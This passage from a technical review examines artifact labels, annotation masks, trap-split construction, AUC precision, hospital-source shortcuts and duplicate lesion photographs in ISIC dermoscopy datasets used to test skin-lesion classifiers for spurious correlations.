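People inspect the images with the highest scores and correct their labels. The method then recalculates the direction, and the cycle repeats. This collects examples efficiently, but an image far down the list keeps the label "no ruler" without anyone having looked at it.

The counts may also differ because the definitions do. Rane and colleagues label the 795 images "microscope lens", which sounds like a complete round frame, while the 9,187 include any image with a darkened corner. Someone counting rulers might likewise include only clearly visible scales and leave out a few stray marks.

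The 260 images are also an unusual sample of images with rulers. Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 between the ruler label and melanoma. With so few labelled images, the correlation can be that high only if about 85% of them show melanoma. The Campinas group's inferred labels have a similar correlation, about 0.15, but if a fifth of the images contain a ruler, only about a third of those show melanoma. A search that ranks images by a network's features may have found mainly one style of ruler, or rulers from one hospital. Anyone who uses the 260 labels to study rulers is studying only that subset, and is probably treating thousands of other images with rulers as if they had none.

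Having a careful reader count the rulers in a random sample of 500 images from the 2019 set would settle most of the disagreement. The reader should find about 5 if the lowest count is right, about 68 if the middle one is, and about 100 if Gómez-Martínez and colleagues' rate is.

### Masks drawn pixel by pixel

The masks in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* show the size and position of artifacts, which yes/no labels don't. Annotators found ink in 621 images and outlined each mark by hand in an image editor. For dark corners, they adjusted a circle until it enclosed the evenly lit area, and everything outside the circle counts as dark.

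Hair and rulers were too laborious to draw this way, so a network called ChimeraNet made the first version of those masks, and annotators corrected it where they thought it necessary. On HAM10000, ChimeraNet classified 98.2% of pixels correctly but had a Jaccard index of only 0.65. Pixel accuracy overstates its performance because most pixels contain no hair, so a mask that missed much of the hair would still get most pixels right.

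The annotators met regularly to agree on what counted as ink or shadow. They then went back over the masks, tightening or loosening the circles and spot-checking the ink. Finally, three reviewers inspected the ink masks and two inspected all the dark-corner masks, and senior investigators helped settle disagreements. The paper does not report how often the reviewers disagreed.

This final audit covered ink and dark corners, and the paper describes no such audit for hair and rulers. The count of 3,445 rulers is therefore the least certain of the three. Since hair and rulers share a mask, anyone building a trap split for rulers would first have to separate the two.

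Ink appears in 2.5% of images here, compared with 17% in the 2018 hand labels. The gap could be real, since the collections differ. The Campinas label also includes stains, which might explain part of the gap.

### The audit of the released splits

*SwordBench* seems to be the only published audit of the released 2018 trap splits. It found that the five sets have similar levels of bias and share many images, so it used only Trap Set 1. The Campinas group does not appear to have published a reply.

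The similar bias across the five sets is probably not a defect, because the 2020 paper presents them as five repeats of the same experiment and averages the results. *SwordBench* describes them as an attempt to provide different strengths of bias, but it seems to confuse the 2020 paper with one from two years later, which introduced the adjustable bias factor with the 2019 images.

The trap sets share test images, a limitation that is largely unavoidable because the pool has only 211 malignant images without a ruler. Trap Set 1 puts 141 of them in its test part, so any other trap set that tests on as many must share at least 71 with it. Five repeats therefore give much less information than five separate tests would, and the spread between their scores understates how much the score could change with new patients.

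The training and test parts alone make up the whole pool of 2,594 images, which confirms that the 259 validation images are also training images. A researcher can fix this by removing them from the training list before training.

More than one version of the files may exist. The sizes listed in *Discover and Cure* add up to 2,598 images, four more than the pool contains, although *SwordBench* copied its files from that paper's repository. Scores in different papers may therefore not come from exactly the same split.

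*SwordBench* kept four of the labelled artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers. It needed at least 500 training images with each artifact to find a reliable direction for it, which ruled out ink (120 images), patches (113), gel borders (281) and the undefined "vasc" label (355). This requirement is specific to the benchmark's method, and a researcher who only wants to train and test a classifier does not have to meet it.

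A gap that matters more for classifiers is that none of the malignant images in the test set has ink, patches or a gel border. The test can therefore show whether a classifier mistakes a harmless lesion with ink beside it for a malignant one, but not whether ink would make it miss a melanoma.

### How precise is a trap score?

Trap Set 1 has about 154 malignant and 618 benign test images. For a classifier that only guesses, the standard error of the AUC with *m* malignant and *n* benign images is

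$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}=\sqrt{\frac{773}{12\times 154\times 618}}\approx 0.026$$

Pure guessing would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 on 95 of 100 such tests. Many published scores on the 2018 splits lie in or near that range.

Comparisons between two methods are more precise because both are tested on the same images. Bissoto and colleagues report how much each method's score varied over the five splits. Learning Not to Learn raised ResNet18's score by 0.067, while the scores of both versions varied by less than 0.02, so the gain is probably real. The average background raised Inception-v4's score by 0.032, not much more than the variation of about 0.02, so that gain could be chance.

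The test parts made from the 2019 images are about eight times as large. If they contain the same share of melanomas as the whole pool, the standard error for guessing is about 0.009. So researchers have to choose between a small test with good labels and a large one with poor labels.

Neither choice helps much with small groups. Only 13 malignant test images in Trap Set 1 have a ruler, and only 10 have dark corners. If a classifier recognised 8 of the 13 melanomas with a ruler, its true recognition rate for such images could be anywhere from about 32% to 86%.

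### Which artifact caused the error?

A low trap score does not show which artifact misled the classifier, and examining the errors does not help much because the artifacts overlap. Of the 618 benign test images, 529 have a ruler and 322 have ink, so at least 233 have both. If a classifier raised many false alarms on images with ink, the rulers could be the cause.

The remedy is to build a separate split for each artifact while holding the others constant. The pool is large enough to do this for rulers, which appear in about half of the images. It is impossible for patches, because only two malignant images contain them. None of the papers reports such splits.

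The score to aim for is also unclear. A classifier that ignored every artifact would not score 1, since some lesions are hard to diagnose, and the lesions in the test part may be harder or easier than average. Nobody knows whether the best score so far on the 2019 splits, 0.77 from GroupDRO tuned on test information, is close to the limit. *SwordBench* points out that natural images come without matching artifact-free copies to compare against.

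### Hospitals and cameras

A split that reverses the link between an artifact and a diagnosis may also reverse the link between the hospital and the diagnosis. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network would use the source of an image as a shortcut. The researchers took nevi and melanomas from two parts of the 2019 set, HAM10000 and the Barcelona collection. In one training set, 80% of the nevi came from HAM10000 and 80% of the melanomas from Barcelona. Another had roughly equal numbers of each combination of source and diagnosis.

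They tested the networks on 250 images of each combination and compared the accuracy for the best and the worst of the four:

| Network | Gap after biased training | Gap after balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Networks trained to identify an image's source were right 99% of the time. The original files are 600 by 450 pixels for HAM10000 and 1024 by 1024 for Barcelona, and the researchers resized all of them to the same square. If that squeezed the HAM10000 images, the distortion alone could have revealed the source, and none of the artifact labels would record it.

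The 80:20 link was deliberate and much stronger than any in the unaltered set. But the natural link between source and melanoma is no weaker than the links between the labelled artifacts and melanoma. The melanoma counts for Barcelona and the other sources give a correlation of about 0.13, close to the figures for rulers and dark corners in the inferred labels. A program that sorts images by ruler and dark corner could easily strengthen the link with source too. A table of hospitals by diagnosis for each part of a split would show whether this happened, but the Campinas papers do not give one.

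Removing the background may not remove such a clue, because some of the regions that Achara and colleagues linked to the source lay over or close to the lesion. Covering the regions most strongly linked to the source narrowed the accuracy gap slightly for the transformer but widened it for the ResNet. Gaps of 0.11 and 0.14 remained after balanced training, which suggests that images from one source may be harder to diagnose than images from the other, even without a strong shortcut.

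Differences between hospitals can also link artifacts to patients. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) studied an image generator trained on ISIC images from ten hospitals. In the generated images, scores from a sex classifier and a melanoma classifier had a correlation of 0.21, which the researchers did not want. To find its source, they estimated how much the correlation changed, on average, when they added each hospital's images to different combinations of the others.

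One hospital contributed most. Its pictures often showed hair, which the researchers associate with male patients, and when they retrained the generator without that hospital's pictures, the correlation fell almost to zero. This is stronger evidence that the hospital caused the correlation than that hair did, because excluding the pictures also removed their other features. Another hospital's images often contained rulers, which Lu and colleagues describe as typical of benign lesions, the opposite of the pattern in the 2018 set. The same artifact may therefore be associated with different diagnoses at different hospitals, and a single ruler label would average those associations.

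### Several photographs of one lesion

Repeated photographs of the same lesion create a different problem, because a network can memorise a lesion in training and so score better on other images of it in the test. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that the 10,015 images in HAM10000 show 7,470 lesions. They used software to rank pairs of images by similarity, inspected the top 1,000, and found another 18 pairs that showed the same lesion under two identity numbers. In DermaMNIST, a widely used miniature version of HAM10000, 641 lesions appear in both the training and the test images.

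Bissoto and colleagues describe assigning images one by one and do not mention keeping photographs of the same lesion together. If they did not, a random 70:30 split would separate two photographs of one lesion 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). HAM10000, which is part of the 2019 set, has 1,956 lesions with more than one photograph, so roughly 800 of its lesions could appear on both sides of the split, and the Barcelona images would add more.

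The effect would also change with the bias factor. At a factor of 1, two photographs of the same lesion would usually go to the same part of the split if they show the same artifacts, but they might be separated if, for example, only one includes a ruler. Part of the change in score between a random split and a full trap could therefore come from having fewer test lesions that also appear in the training set.

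Having photographs of the same lesion in both the training and test sets should raise scores, so this overlap can't explain why standard training scored as low as 0.58. It might have contributed to the recovery to 0.727 with NoiseCrop, if the network recognised some lesions from training. Repeating the test with all photographs of each lesion on the same side of the split would show how much the overlap matters.

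Some images also appear in the challenge sets of more than one year. In earlier work, Abhishek and colleagues found that 706 of the 900 images in the 2016 training set are also in both the 2017 and 2018 training sets. Anyone who trains on one year's images and tests on a trap split from another year should remove the shared images first.

The repeated photographs could also be useful because some pairs show the same lesion with and without an artifact. Among the least similar pictures of the same lesion, Abhishek and colleagues found some that differed in artifacts such as rulers and gel bubbles. The Campinas group thought such pairs of real photographs would be expensive to collect. The angle and magnification often change too, so the comparisons are imperfect, but they would avoid the unnatural edges of a pasted ruler.
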